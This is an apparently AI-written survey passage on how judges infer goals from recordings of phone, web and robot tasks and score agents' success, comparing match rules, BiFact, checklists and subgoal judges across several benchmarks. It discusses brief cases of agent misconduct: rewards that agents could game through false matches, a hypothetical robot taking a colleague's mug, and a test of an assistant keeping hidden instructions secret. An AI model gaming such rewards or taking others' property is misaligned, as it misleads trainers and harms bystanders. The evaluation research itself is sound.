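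Other graded scores have less structure than BiFact. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for inferring phone users' intentions, converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score can therefore reflect that "book a taxi" and "order a ride" are close in meaning. But the cosine is the same whichever description comes first, so it can't show which one includes more requirements.

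*R^3* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason, uses a prompt that compares two instructions for moving blocks. Instructions that match in wording score 1, or 0.5 if only an adverb differs. Instructions that differ in wording score 0.25 if an image of the scene indicates that they would move the same block and leave the blocks in the same final positions. This scoring takes the environment into account, as satisfaction does, but gives far more credit for wording than for outcome. A judge of the coffee errand should give more credit for outcome, because the user cares about the coffee, not how the judge describes it.

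A comparison should arguably not depend on wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies this standard to models that score robots directly, by varying the wording of the goal for a fixed recording and checking whether the scores stay stable. The three yes-or-no rules meet the standard in principle, because matching descriptions are fulfilled by the same trajectories. BiFact may not, because its score depends on how the model divides a sentence into facts. If the model treats "coffee in the white mug" as one fact, the first errand's recall is 1/2 and its F1 falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Caduri and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting each reference description once and reusing the result in every later comparison.

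### Agreement with people, and how much the judge should write

Caduri and colleagues tested BiFact on 400 pairs of descriptions that people had already labeled as the same task or not. They used a tenth of the pairs to choose the threshold score for a match and the rest for the test. BiFact's results matched the human labels better than those of eight other measures, with a kappa of 0.51. The next best measure, a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, reached 0.47.

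When a metric serves as a reward, the kinds of error it makes matter more than its overall agreement with people. People confirmed only 66% of the matches that BiFact reported, compared with 90% for the runner-up, but BiFact found 80% of the true matches and the runner-up only 47%. An agent in training would be rewarded for BiFact's false matches, so its higher kappa is a poor reason to prefer it as a reward. With a higher pass mark, BiFact would probably report fewer false matches but miss more true ones.

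In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) used BiFact to grade small models that infer from a recording what a user wanted. When they repeated the scoring, the results had a standard deviation of 0.016. That is small for a whole set of recordings, but the score for a single task with three facts is less stable, because one changed answer moves precision or recall by a third.

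One system summarises each screen, then has a second model write the goal from the summaries. Skipping the second model's training made it wordier. Recall rose from 0.75 to 0.80, but precision fell from 0.81 to 0.72 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.72. The users' behaviour in the recordings was the same, so the style of the model inferring the goal can alone affect these scores about as much as a modest difference between two agents would.

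Cohen and colleagues say a good description should be faithful (it includes only things that happened), comprehensive (it includes everything needed to repeat the task) and relevant (it includes nothing more). Under the sufficiency rule, the judge can largely ignore relevance, because extra true details do no harm. Anyone using this rule should therefore ask the judge for as much detail as possible, which removes most of the risk of rejecting good work for vagueness. However, the details must still be true, and the wordier model also made more errors.

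### Where the guarantee breaks down

The sufficiency rule protects against false acceptance only if the trajectory fulfils the inferred goal. When Berkovitch and colleagues checked goals written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they found that the recordings did not fulfil 12–22% of them. If the judge misreads the blue mug as white, the inferred goal will match the instruction exactly and be accepted under every rule.

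The judge of satisfaction also has to be accurate, and GPT-4o agreed with people only moderately (a kappa of 0.48). Some conventions that suit the study of human users would also be dangerous for scoring agents. For example, the prompt for GPT-4o treats "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable, so an agent that put a coffee machine in the cart and stopped would pass as having bought it.

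Under the guidance for human annotators, a specific request, such as reserving a Chevrolet Colorado truck, generally does not satisfy a general one, such as reserving a truck, because the available trucks may change and the general request might then lead to a different choice. This makes sense for inferring what a user had in mind, but for an agent it contradicts the plain definition, since anyone who reserves a Colorado has reserved a truck. It would also bring back the false rejections that the sufficiency rule was meant to avoid.

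Finally, satisfaction covers only "reasonable" trajectories, and the annotators' guidance assumes a user who is proficient with the software. If every reasonable way of making coffee in a kitchen involves a mug, then "make coffee" satisfies "make coffee in a mug". But if a half-trained robot brews the coffee into a vase, the rule still counts "make coffee" as a match, even though the robot didn't follow the instruction to use a mug.

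### Fulfilling an instruction without aiming at it

Suppose the user asks for coffee in the white mug. The robot habitually takes the nearest mug, which happens to be white this morning, so it fulfills the instruction by accident. A judge who knows about the habit and wants to state the robot's aim will write "make coffee in the nearest mug". That goal doesn't satisfy the instruction, because another mug could be nearest tomorrow, so the attempt fails under the sufficiency rule. A judge who describes only what happened will write "make coffee in the white mug", and the attempt passes.

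Both judges are right, because one describes what the robot was aiming at and the other describes what it did. The user at the desk cares mainly that the coffee came in the right mug. Someone training the robot also wants to know whether it will bring the right mug tomorrow. If the white mug is equally likely to be in any of four places, this robot will get it right on about one morning in four.

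Some judges check only whether the instruction was fulfilled. *DAEDALUS* (2026), which has agents learn from tasks they set themselves, tells its judge to go by the effects visible in the trajectory, not the agent's claims, and to give competent work the benefit of the doubt on incidental details the judge can't see. This judge would pass the robot with the lucky mug. For agents that answer questions on the web, *EVIDENT* (2026) also checks whether the agent saw the evidence for its final answer on screen. An agent that answers from what it already knew can look right, but it may be wrong as soon as the page changes.

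Accidental fulfilment also makes recordings of people hard to interpret. In one of Berkovitch and colleagues' cases, the task was to turn the WiFi on when it was already on. The recording fulfilled the task, but annotators who didn't know the task wrote a more general goal, such as showing the WiFi settings. Cohen and colleagues mention a user who sets out to delete all emails from a certain sender and finds that there aren't any. The recording would not show that the user meant to delete anything. In both cases, comparing the inferred goal with the original request would give a mismatch, although nothing was left to do.

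The mismatch can also arise between two equally specific goals. A user in Berkovitch and colleagues' data wanted a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck on the list was also the cheapest, and both annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest. The booking fulfilled both descriptions, but fulfilling one does not guarantee fulfilling the other, so the inferred goal fails all three yes-or-no rules. Adding detail to the inferred goal would help only if the detail included the wheel size. "Book the cheapest truck, which has 12-inch wheels" would pass the sufficiency rule, although it still gets the user's reason wrong.

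The opposite problem occurs when a robot told to make coffee in the white mug reaches for it but picks up the blue one by mistake. A judge who correctly infers the robot's goal will write "make coffee in the white mug". This matches the instruction, so the robot gets full marks even though it used the wrong mug. Judges who are better at inferring goals will give full marks in such cases more often.

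To score fulfilment, the comparison therefore also needs to check that the trajectory fulfils the inferred goal, and accept only if it does and the goal satisfies the instruction. Berkovitch and colleagues' annotators already judge both. For an agent, a model could check the trajectory against the inferred goal without seeing the instruction, so the instruction would still not influence how the actions are interpreted. The robot that grabbed the wrong mug would then fail. To score aim instead, an evaluator would leave out the trajectory check and accept that a robot can pass without delivering what the user asked for.

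## The levels people and models choose when they infer goals from recorded tasks

How well any comparison rule works depends on how much detail judges put into the goals they write. Berkovitch and colleagues measured this with recordings that other researchers had made to train agents. For each recording, someone wrote an instruction, and a person then carried it out on a website or an Android phone while software stored the screens and actions. Berkovitch and colleagues hid the instruction and had people and models infer it from the recording.

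### How often people and models recover the instruction

The web recordings came from the Mind2Web dataset, and the phone recordings from Android in the Zoo, a filtered part of a larger collection. Two language-technology practitioners who didn't know the datasets each wrote goals for 50 recordings from each dataset. Spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 100 goals per dataset. An annotator then looked at each recording and judged whether fulfilling the written goal would also fulfill the original instruction, and vice versa.

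| Descriptions compared | Web: match | Web: partial match | Web: no match | Android: match | Android: partial match | Android: no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's goals and the instruction | 80% | 13% | 7% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| One person's goals and the other's | 81% | 10% | 9% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4's goals and the instruction | 44% | 42% | 14% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini's goals and the instruction | 58% | 22% | 20% | 57% | 26% | 17% |

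The annotators had already removed every recording that didn't fulfill its instruction. If an agent had produced the web recordings, the match rule would therefore have wrongly rejected 20% of its attempts when people inferred the goals, 42% when Gemini did and 56% when GPT-4 did.

The sufficiency rule would have rejected fewer attempts, but the table doesn't show how many, because it doesn't separate partial matches that were too general from those that were too specific. With GPT-4's goals, the rule would have accepted 44% of the web attempts if every partial match was too general, and 86% if every one was too specific.

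With only 100 goals from each model, Gemini's lead of 14 percentage points on the web is barely larger than chance could explain. Gemini also led in a larger automatic comparison, in which GPT-4o compared both models' goals with the instructions for all 1,013 web recordings in the test set. It found matches for 54% of Gemini's goals and 42% of GPT-4's.

On Android, GPT-4o found matches in 34% of cases for GPT-4 and 36% for Gemini, far fewer than the annotator had found. This may be because GPT-4o agreed only moderately with people. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o scored the whole Android test set, including the kind of recordings that annotators had rejected, which made up 17% of the Android examples they checked.

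### Why people leave details out

On Android, the two people's goals matched each other 94% of the time but matched the instruction only 76% of the time. When two people independently write the same goal and both miss the instruction, the recording probably didn't contain the missing detail, and Berkovitch and colleagues found that this was usually the case. The instruction was often more specific than the people's goals, and in most of these cases the phone was already in the state the user wanted. For example, "Turn WiFi on" became "Show WiFi settings" when WiFi was already on. Similarly, if a robot is told to switch off a coffee machine that is already off, the recording would only show the robot looking at the machine.

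On web tasks, people also tended to write goals that were more general than the instruction. According to Berkovitch and colleagues, people include the most natural requirement unless an action suggests a less likely one, and leave the requirement out if none seems probable. A Bayesian judge would similarly rely on the prior when the evidence is weak. The two people who thought the truck was chosen for its price had seen no earlier action that suggested the wheels mattered. If the user had filtered the list by wheel size, these two people could have inferred the real reason.

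In the phone shopping tasks, people struggled to see why the user had chosen an item when the instruction was to pick the cheapest one or the first result.

For 72% of the web recordings, the instruction and both people's goals all matched. For 24%, only two of the three matched, and for 4% none did. Berkovitch and colleagues conclude that most Mind2Web recordings are probably unambiguous.

That seems right for these websites, but it may not hold for a household robot. Someone who uses a website often types a search or ticks a filter, which records a requirement in words, but a robot that picks up a blue mug leaves no such record. The phone results fit this explanation, since both people and models did well on tasks where a typed search showed what the user wanted.

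### GPT-4 wrote general goals and Gemini specific ones

GPT-4 tended to infer goals that were more general than the instruction, while Gemini's were more specific. This is based on a reading of the goals, including a closer look at 30 mismatches from web tasks. GPT-4 often left out crucial details. Gemini usually captured the main point but got dates, numbers or places wrong. In one phone shopping task, Gemini copied a headset's full product name into the goal, including its colours and the five gaming platforms it works with.

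Berkovitch and colleagues also call some of GPT-4's goals abstract, but they use the word for two different problems. About 12% of the goals GPT-4 gave for web tasks began with "Navigate", and for some shopping tasks it suggested that the user wanted to log into an account or decline the insurance offered with a purchase. Declining insurance is a concrete action, but it is too low in the means-end order because the shopper does it on the way to buying something. A judge who wrote "press the button" for the coffee errand would make the same mistake, and asking that judge to be more specific would not help.

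Both models sometimes inferred goals that included information the user could not have had at the start. If a user wanted recent news about Apple's stock and opened an article, a model might write that the user wanted to read that particular article. Similarly, "watch the top-rated movie trailer" became "watch The Dark Knight trailer". The models had the whole recording, including how each search ended, and they treated the result as what the user had been looking for. A judge who sees the robot return with a blue mug can easily do the same.

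The scoring may have penalised overly specific goals more heavily than vague ones. Under the guidance that a specific request generally doesn't satisfy a general one, an overly specific goal could count as a complete mismatch. The figures are consistent with this. On the web, 20 of Gemini's 100 goals had no match with the instruction, but the recording failed to fulfil only 13 of the 100, so at least seven goals were fulfilled and still counted as complete mismatches. On Android there were at least five. GPT-4 had as many complete mismatches as unfulfilled goals on both datasets, so it may have had no such cases.

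The people and the models also received different guidance, which weakens the comparison between them. Berkovitch and colleagues told the people to assume that users knew what a website was for but not what it currently contained. They also told them to consider, when the website had filled in a setting by default, whether a user would have had that value in mind beforehand. The models received neither piece of advice. They were prompted to describe every screenshot and then summarise the goal concisely with all pertinent details. The models might include less excess detail if they received the people's guidance. The comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini is more reliable because both had the same prompt.

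### Summarising each step and discarding the guesses

Cohen and colleagues tried to get small models to include the right details by splitting the work into two stages. In the first stage, a model summarises each step of the recording, with the steps before and after it as context. It lists what is relevant on the screen and what the user did. It puts any guess about the user's purpose in a separate field called "speculative intent", which the system discards. In the second stage, another model reads the summaries without these guesses and writes the overall goal.

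Cohen and colleagues chose this format after two simpler requests failed. When they asked for concise summaries, the model left out crucial details. When they asked for comprehensive ones that included the user's intent, it speculated so much that the guesses could mislead the second stage. The extra field gives the model somewhere to put its guesses. (The prompt they print for this stage doesn't include the field, so other researchers would have to reconstruct it.)

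For the coffee errand, the summary of one step might list four mugs on a rack, the robot taking the blue one, and a guess that the robot is tidying up. Without the guess, the second model has to infer the robot's purpose from the whole errand.

The two-stage method worked well for a small model. On Mind2Web, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B reached a BiFact F1 of 0.75 with this method, compared with 0.66 when it reasoned through the whole recording in one pass. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73 in one pass. The scores were closer on AndroidControl, a collection of phone recordings, where the small model scored 0.63 with two stages and 0.59 in one pass, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.63 in one pass. A person who compared 20 pairs of web goals from the small model preferred the two-stage version in 12 cases and the one-pass version in four.

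Cohen and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. These are the results on Mind2Web:

| Version of the system | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| No neighbouring steps as context | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Free-form summaries, with no field to discard | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Second model trained on untrimmed instructions | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Second model not trained | 0.72 | 0.80 |

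The neighbouring steps make the description more specific, because they help the model work out what the user did and so recover details. Recall rises by five points, and precision improves slightly.

Discarding guesses about purpose should move the description from ends toward means, but the measured effect is small. Precision rises by about two points and recall by one, which is close to how much the scores vary when the same goals are scored repeatedly. The test removed the whole format, not just the speculative field, so it doesn't show the effect of the field alone.

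Removing details from the training instructions makes the description of the goal more general. Some of the original instructions contained details missing from the summaries, and a model trained on these instructions learned to add details it had no evidence for. Cohen and colleagues therefore had a language model remove those details before training. The trained model then captured slightly fewer of the instruction's details, but a larger share of what it wrote was correct.

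Their three criteria for a good description also conflict. Mentioning the blue mug makes a description more comprehensive but less relevant. A faithful description can rarely include a purpose that the recording doesn't show, such as the user's nine o'clock call.

When the complete system made mistakes, its goals tended to be too general. Cohen and colleagues examined 20 of its goals by hand. In six cases the summaries lacked an important detail, and in eight the second model left out an important detail that the summaries contained. Four goals included something invented, but none included a correct but irrelevant detail.

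### Instructions have a level too

Cohen and colleagues also counted the separate facts in each description, which comes close to measuring its level directly. The averages were:

| Source of the description | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 4.4 facts | 3.0 facts |
| Model working in one go | 2.8 facts | 2.5 facts |
| Two-stage system, untrained | 4.4 facts | 4.0 facts |

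On the web, the untrained two-stage system wrote as many facts as the instructions contained and beat the single-stage method, with an F1 of 0.72 against 0.66. On phones, it wrote a third more facts than the instructions contained and did worse, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.59. The system was wordy on both datasets, which helped only where the instructions were wordy too. A judge can therefore describe goals at a level that suits one set of users but not another.

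Asking for detail doesn't guarantee it, either. The one-go prompt told the model to include every specific detail it observed, yet the goals it wrote had fewer facts than the instructions on both datasets. The prompt also asked for one concise sentence, while the prompt for writing a goal from the summaries allowed two or three. The length limit may have mattered more than the request for detail.

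Counting facts can miss differences in level. "Make coffee" and "get the user ready for her call" could each count as one fact, although the second is much higher in the means-end order. The content can also differ when the counts are equal. On web tasks, the untrained system wrote as many facts as the instructions contained, but only 72% of its facts followed from the instructions.

The scores are even less informative about purposes because Cohen and colleagues had a model remove anything irrelevant to the user's objective from the AndroidControl instructions. In one example from their prompt, a user who is tired of the bustle of the world and wants a peaceful mind asks for a recording of "Casta diva". The cleaned instruction keeps only the request for the song. This was reasonable, since the user's taps on the phone would not show a wish for peace of mind. But the deleted words gave the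 user's purpose, so a model that guessed it correctly would lose points for including it.

Even after the cleaning, people who checked 100 of the instructions against the recordings changed about 30% of them. Cohen and colleagues also had experts write goals from 100 phone recordings. When they used these goals as the reference instead of the instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall rose from 0.75 to 0.86. So some of the details it had apparently missed were probably never visible in the recordings, as with the WiFi that was already on.

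### What newer benchmarks measure

Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *FC-MIR*, point out that one recording can have possible intents at different levels of abstraction. Their system, built for Chinese phone apps, has a model describe separately what the user did and what the user wanted. Four experts scored the answers for 30 recordings, with one score for the accuracy of details and another for whether the intent was reasonable. Doubao-1.5, a commercial model, received 91% of the available points for details and 90% for intent.

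The experts agreed with one another somewhat more about details than about intents. Averaged over the six pairs of experts, kappa was 0.60 for details and 0.44 for intents. But kappa can be low when nearly every score is high, and the gap in percentage agreement was small. Two experts gave the same score 81% of the time for details and 76% for intents. This is weak evidence that people find intents harder to judge than details.

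Models in this study were often too vague, even though the prompt told them to avoid vague generalisations. Yang and colleagues counted 22 problems with understanding intent, 19 of which involved missing, unspecific or vague information. In one case, a user filtered for laptops priced from 500 to 900, and the model wrote only that the user wanted information about laptops.

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to include more detail by rewarding it for similarity to a reference description and for mentioning numbers and places. Before training, its description of a user's bubble tea order left out the ice and the 30% sugar, and afterwards it included both. The sugar level clearly mattered to that user, but a reward for numbers encourages a model to mention them whether or not they matter. Similarly, a reward for colours would encourage it to mention the blue mug in every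 description of the coffee errand.

In another example from Yang and colleagues, models infer a goal too high in the means-end order. A user looked at a concert's details, reviews and ticket-buying guide, then returned to the concert's main page. All four models they discuss wrote that the user wanted to buy or book tickets. Yang and colleagues call one of these answers relatively accurate, and it may well be what the user had in mind. But the reference description of the recording includes no purchase, so the recording would not fulfil that goal by the standard of Berkovitch and colleagues, and a judge would be wrong to credit an agent with achieving it.

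For Act2Intention, Yan and colleagues used recordings from 90 people's phones. Whenever a participant switched apps, a box asked them to describe briefly what they were using the current app for. An advantage of this method is that the reference answers come from the users themselves, but each answer covers only one visit to one app. Someone who looks up a restaurant and then books a taxi has two recorded intentions, and "go out for dinner" can't be the right answer to either. The researchers also rewrote the participants' answers as concise task descriptions, which may have removed some of their larger purposes.

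Yan and colleagues had models divide a stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. They scored the descriptions by cosine similarity to the reference, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.32, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.29 and GPT-4o 0.25. Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.24 to 0.49. It then divided the actions perfectly, so the remaining errors must have come from the descriptions. The cosine score doesn't measure the level of a description, but Yan and colleagues also examined 100 correctly divided recordings and attributed most of the low scores to goals that were too general or lacked details.

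Yan and colleagues also end each action's description with its purpose, the kind of guess that Cohen and colleagues discard. Including purposes probably moves the final description higher in the means-end order, though Yan and colleagues do not test that.

Act2Intention appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so its results don't show what current models do. Yan and colleagues state that testing additional models would not affect their overall conclusions. That may be true of the benefit of training, but it is doubtful for the level that models choose. GPT-4 and Gemini leaned in opposite directions when given the same prompt, so newer models could lean either way.

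Repeating the experiment by Berkovitch and colleagues with current models would be fairly inexpensive. This time, people and models should receive the same guidance, and the results should show whether each partially matching goal was more general or more specific than the real one. It would also help to ask both groups separately for the user's purpose and for the details that mattered, because a model can describe one at too high a level and the other at too low a level.

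## How judges of AI agents fix the level

Suppose a user tells an office robot, "make me a coffee". The shelf has no clean mugs, so the robot takes one from the desk of her colleague Daniel. The mug has his name on it. The robot makes the coffee and brings it to her. Most people would say that the robot carried out the instruction and also did something it shouldn't have.

The designer of a judge has to decide whether its descriptions should mention the mug. The four serious candidates for the right level are the level of the instruction's wording, the most specific description the evidence supports, the description the agent itself uses to guide its actions, and several levels at once.

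### Four answers to the question of level

The obvious choice is to describe the agent's goal at the level of the instruction's wording. Someone who says "make me a coffee" has left the mug, the route and the machine's settings to the robot, so a judge who checks anything more specific enforces requirements that nobody set. Using the instruction's level also avoids false mismatches caused by extra detail. The judge describes the robot's goal as "make the user a coffee", and the robot passes.

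The wording of an instruction is incomplete because people leave out whatever they think goes without saying. The user didn't add "but not in Daniel's mug" because it didn't occur to her that she needed to. It is probably true that ordinary requests imply such conditions and that a competent judge will infer them. But the judge is then deciding which unstated conditions count, which gives up most of the idea of relying on the wording. A judge who doesn't see the instruction can't use its level at all. Other instructions from the same user would show that judge how much detail she usually gives, but not whether she cares which mug is used.

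A judge could instead write down everything that the recording supports: "take the mug marked 'Daniel' from his desk, make coffee in it and bring it to the user". Including too much seems safer because a later comparison can't recover an omitted detail, but a recording supports an enormous number of details, including which gripper the robot used and which side of the printer it passed. Including the mug also doesn't settle whether the robot should pass. The detailed goal satisfies the instruction, so the robot passes under the sufficiency rule even though the description says it took Daniel's mug. Under the match rule it fails, but so would a robot that used one of the office's own mugs if the description mentioned the mug's colour.

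The best reply is that describing an attempt and deciding whether it was acceptable are separate jobs. A second judge could ask, for each detail the instruction doesn't mention, whether the user or anyone else would object to it. That judge would notice if the agent took a mug with a name on it. If only the people in the office know whose mug it is, the recording doesn't support the description "take Daniel's mug".

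A judge could also use the description that guides the agent's actions, which in people is the prepotent identity. If the robot has such a description, knowing it would be very useful to a trainer, who could use it to predict what the robot will do next. Once the shelf is full of clean mugs, a robot that wanted any clean mug will leave Daniel's alone, but one that has learned to fetch mugs from desks will still take it. Judging at this level also excuses the robot, however. It would have taken the mug even if nobody owned it, so by Anscombe's test taking a colleague's property was not part of its goal, which is accurately described as "make coffee in a clean mug".

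Someone who favours this level can answer that we need to know the robot's aim to know what to fix. A robot that never read the name needs to look more carefully, while one that read it and carried on needs to learn a rule about other people's things. That is a good reason to infer the aim, but not to base the reward on it alone, because Daniel loses his mug in both cases.

Finally, a judge can describe the attempt at several levels and give each its own verdict. For example, it can check whether the robot made coffee, brought it to the user, and left other people's belongings alone. The robot passes the first two and fails the third, which is close to what most people would say. However, reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the problem of choosing a level becomes one of choosing weights. With equal weights, the robot scores 2/3, and a robot that never moved scores 1/3 for leaving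 the mug where it was. If a robot has to pass every item, both score 0.

The weights are at least open to inspection, though, and designers can change them without judging the attempts again. They could also make the item about belongings a condition for any reward, and give partial credit for the coffee and the delivery. This seems the best of the four answers, provided somebody thinks of the item about belongings, because a list based on the instruction alone would contain only the coffee and perhaps the delivery.

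### One verdict on the whole attempt

The simplest judges give one verdict on the whole attempt, usually at roughly the level of the instruction. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 516 attempts at 155 tasks. The judge gives a single verdict for tasks with files, databases and office software, but for web research it checks the agent's answer one item at a time. The basic prompt for files and databases is close to the match rule, since it allows a pass only if every required step is present, the output has exactly the specified format, and the agent added nothing extra or disallowed. The basic prompt for office software asks whether the attempt achieves "the intended goal" and leaves the judge to work out the level of that goal.

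A judge still has to interpret the instruction. In one task, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder called "duplicates". It left one copy of each in place. The benchmark's checking script requires every copy to move. The judge considered this strict reading and stated the reasoning behind it, but also considered a lenient reading that lets one copy stay. It passed the attempt because the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent".

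Shi and colleagues mainly tested whether a judge does better with tools that let it inspect the files, query the database or click through the document. Across all tasks, tools raised the F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77.

For office software, though, the judge with tools also worked at a different level. Its prompt tells it to identify the task's "core objective" and to treat any feature named in the instruction as just one way of achieving it. If a user asked for coffee made with the espresso button and the robot made the same drink another way, this judge should pass the result. The prompt for files and databases doesn't include this guidance.

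| Tasks | Prompt with tools asks for the core objective | Gain in F1, GPT-5 mini | Gain in F1, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | yes | 31 | 25 |
| Documents | yes | 24 | 9 |
| Spreadsheets | yes | 18 | 10 |
| Files | no | 7 | 12 |
| Databases | no | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5 mini improved most where the prompt had raised the level. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows this pattern clearly only for presentations, and some groups are small (24 attempts for documents, 42 for presentations). On presentations, GPT-5 mini without tools wrongly failed 67% of the successful attempts, and with tools it wrongly failed 29%. The share of failed attempts that it wrongly passed barely changed (14% without tools, 16% with them). Seeing the finished slides or reading the task more generously could explain these results, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

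A judge who checks whether the core objective was met would probably pass the office robot, because the user has her coffee. One who forbids anything "disallowed" might fail it, but would first have to decide whether that includes taking Daniel's mug.

### Checklists judged item by item

A checklist replaces one verdict with several smaller ones. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides checklists for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, which holds the emails, bank records and orders of one fictional user. In one task, the user wants to send Pam a hundred dollars. The agent must first check in a chat app that she is a contact, and must add a memo to the transfer. A checklist for this task can list the payment, the check and the memo as separate items, although the payment is the purpose, the check is a precaution and the memo is a detail.

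The lists have between 3 and 13 items. A coding agent drafted them and the researchers reviewed them. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, considers one item at a time, with the instruction, all the agent's actions and all the screenshots in front of it. If $v_{i,r}$ is its verdict on item $r$ of task $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the score for the task is

$$s_i = \sum_r w_{i,r}\, v_{i,r}, \qquad \sum_r w_{i,r} = 1,$$

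where the weights $w_{i,r}$ reflect how important each item is. Jang and colleagues report the average score, which gives partial credit, and the share of tasks in which every item passed. Both columns below come from the same runs and the same verdicts.

| Agent | Every item passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
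| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Opus scores seven times as high as the larger Qwen model when every item has to pass, but less than twice as high with partial credit. The figures also suggest that Opus's failures cluster in certain tasks. If it had failed items at random, with an average score of 82% it would have completed only about 25–30% of tasks.

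Some of the failures concern how the agent did the task. Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations for failed items and found that the most common problem was stopping too early (354 cases), followed by skipping a required app (323). An agent that skips an app could still give the user the right answer, so a judge that looked only for the core objective might have passed some of these attempts.

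The best models judge single rubric items about as reliably as people do. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 items that people had labelled, 1,615 about research reports and 843 about the work of coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of satisfied items that the judge recognised and the percentage of unsatisfied items that it recognised. Random guessing scores 50, and so does passing every item, even though that would be correct for the 83% of coding items that are satisfied.

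Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports (94.7), and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding (89.4). Two groups of people averaged 94.5 and 90.5, measured against final labels they had helped to produce. Small error rates compound over a list. If a judge recognises 90% of satisfied items and its mistakes are independent, a flawless attempt passes all six items on a list only 53% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found that leading models made two main kinds of mistake, and both resemble reading an item at the wrong level of generality. Sometimes a model accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole item, like reading "coffee in the white mug" as "coffee". At other times a model added requirements that the item didn't contain. In Agent-ValueBench, too, the most common disagreement arose because the model gave too much credit for partly satisfied criteria. How strict a model is can depend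 on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and permissive about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse.

In one of their examples, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention this rule. It refuses to paste the key but cites the rule as its reason. The checklist item asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge model passed this item because the assistant had protected the key. It counted success on one requirement as success on another, as a judge would if it passed the robot on "used a permitted mug" because the coffee arrived.

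Peng and colleagues obtained these reliability figures after removing items that called for subjective judgement, combined several independent conditions or couldn't be settled from the record. They would probably have removed "The robot helped the user", so the figures are poor evidence of how well models judge broad purposes. All the models in this test did worse when a prompt contained four or five items about a coding agent than when it contained one, often by more than ten points. The changes were small and mixed for research reports, which are about a seventh as long. If a recording is long, it is therefore better to ask for verdicts at different levels in separate prompts.

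Whether a checklist catches the stolen mug depends on where its items come from. About 40% of the coding items that Peng and colleagues used concern standing rules that apply whatever the user asks for, such as a project's written guidelines. An office could likewise add "don't take things from other people's desks" to the checklist for every errand.

### A subgoal for every step

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge links every step of an attempt to a subgoal. The 305 tasks are long, such as preparing a workbook, a report and a presentation for a quarterly review. A model splits each task into subgoals that each have one objective, need one application and are either complete or not. People then correct the list, which has nine subgoals on average. These rules fix the level of description in advance, partly by the boundaries between applications, which may have little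 to do with the user's purposes.

For each step, the judge answers four questions: which subgoal the agent was working towards, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. In an example from the guidelines for human annotators, the agent has to add a slide titled "Closing remarks" to a presentation and save the file under a new name. Clicking the "New Slide" button targets the subgoal "create a slide at the end of the presentation", and makes progress if the slide appears. The first question separates the agent's aim from what it achieved, which the last two questions cover. The two are easy to confuse when the judge infers only a single goal.

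In the coffee errand, reaching for Daniel's mug would target the subgoal "get a clean mug", and picking it up would complete that subgoal. Human annotators can record that a step served no subgoal on the list, but the model is instructed to give at least one subgoal per step where possible. It may therefore record an unwanted action as useful work.

Wang and colleagues compared the judge's answers with human labels at three levels. The step score is the macro-F1 averaged over the four questions. The subgoal score is the percentage of subgoals for which the judge got the final status right, complete or not. For the task score, they take the percentage of a task's subgoals that the judge counts as complete, find how far it lies from the percentage that people count, average this gap over all tasks and subtract it from 100. These are the results for three sizes of GPT-5.6, each at its highest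 reasoning setting, and for a second person:

| Judge | Step | Subgoal | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| A second person | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

The measures differ too much between levels to conclude that models judge subgoals and tasks better than single steps. The step score alone includes the questions about feasibility and progress, on which Sol scored only 61.9 and 74.7. On completion, the one question that all three levels share, Sol scored 94.3 for steps and 94.1 for subgoals. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the step score for completion covers only the steps on which the judge had answered the other three questions correctly.

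A judge's errors can also cancel out in the task score. If a judge wrongly passes one of ten subgoals and wrongly fails another, it is right about only 80% of the subgoals but gets a perfect task score.

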